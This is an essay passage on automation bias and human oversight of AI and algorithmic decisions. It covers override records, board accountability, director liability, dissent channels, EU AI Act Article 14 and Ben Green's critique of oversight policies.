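Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, support holding people responsible for accuracy. For *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from relying on the aid. In an earlier study, telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A rule may therefore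 add little for people who already take their responsibility seriously, and requiring a signature may not make others feel responsible.

An override record is most useful for frequent decisions. It should include the recommendation, the decision, the reason and the outcome, whether the advice was accepted or rejected. If a manager's overrides are right in 60 of 100 cases, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is barely enough to suggest that the overrides help. A manager who overrides a pricing tool twice a working day would have 100 cases in ten weeks, while a board that overrides two large recommendations a year would need 50 years.

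For rare decisions, the board has to record how it decided. The record can include who checked each important claim and what evidence that person saw. If the finance director's name is beside "revenue is stable", he can't assume that somebody else read the customer's contract. The board can sometimes learn from a refusal too. If it decides against buying the motor maker and the rival bidder goes ahead, the rival's accounts may later show whether the refusal was wise.

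Legal liability can encourage this kind of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, based on a 20-minute talk and no documents about the price. The court objected to how they had decided, and didn't need to show that the price was too low. Delaware soon let companies protect directors from paying damages for such carelessness, so the rule lost much of its force.

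Holding directors liable for bad results would be riskier, because it would give them even more reason to protect themselves by following a respected AI adviser. Delaware law already protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. It isn't settled whether that protection covers advice from an AI system. If courts treated such advice as expert advice without asking how directors had checked it, the safest course for a director would be to approve whatever the system recommended.

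Organisations can also protect people who disagree. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can send objections to senior officials, who have to reply. Department rules forbid punishing anyone for using it. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not change his policy, perhaps rightly. The right to a reply leaves a record that the leader heard the objection, but it doesn't give dissenters a vote, nor should it. A company could give its analysts a similar route to an independent director, so that they can question a valuation without going through the executive who wants the deal.

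### When the law requires human oversight

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

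EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Article 14 from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk list includes screening job applicants but not advising a chief executive on which company to buy, so the law wouldn't cover the AI that recommended buying the motor factory.

The requirements match much of what a usable veto needs, including competence and the authority to say no, but they are hard to meet. Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart.

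Green's larger objection is that such rules can make matters worse. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official can't detect its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system. The file reviews in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were a safeguard of this kind.

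He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. The process would be slow, and an agency that wants an algorithm can commission favourable evidence, but somebody would have to test the overseers before the agency relied on them.

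Article 14 may allow such a test, because it requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could ask a bank how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch and how many right ones they reject. The bank could estimate these numbers partly by planting errors. If the reviewers catch almost none, more training might help, but the bank may have to choose between dropping the system and openly letting it decide.

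Green's argument supports dropping the AI, at least where governments make decisions about people's freedom or income. For routine business decisions that the AI clearly makes better than the staff, the evidence on overrides supports letting it decide. The company would then name an executive who answers for the system's results and can switch it off, and would stop describing the reviewers as a safeguard.
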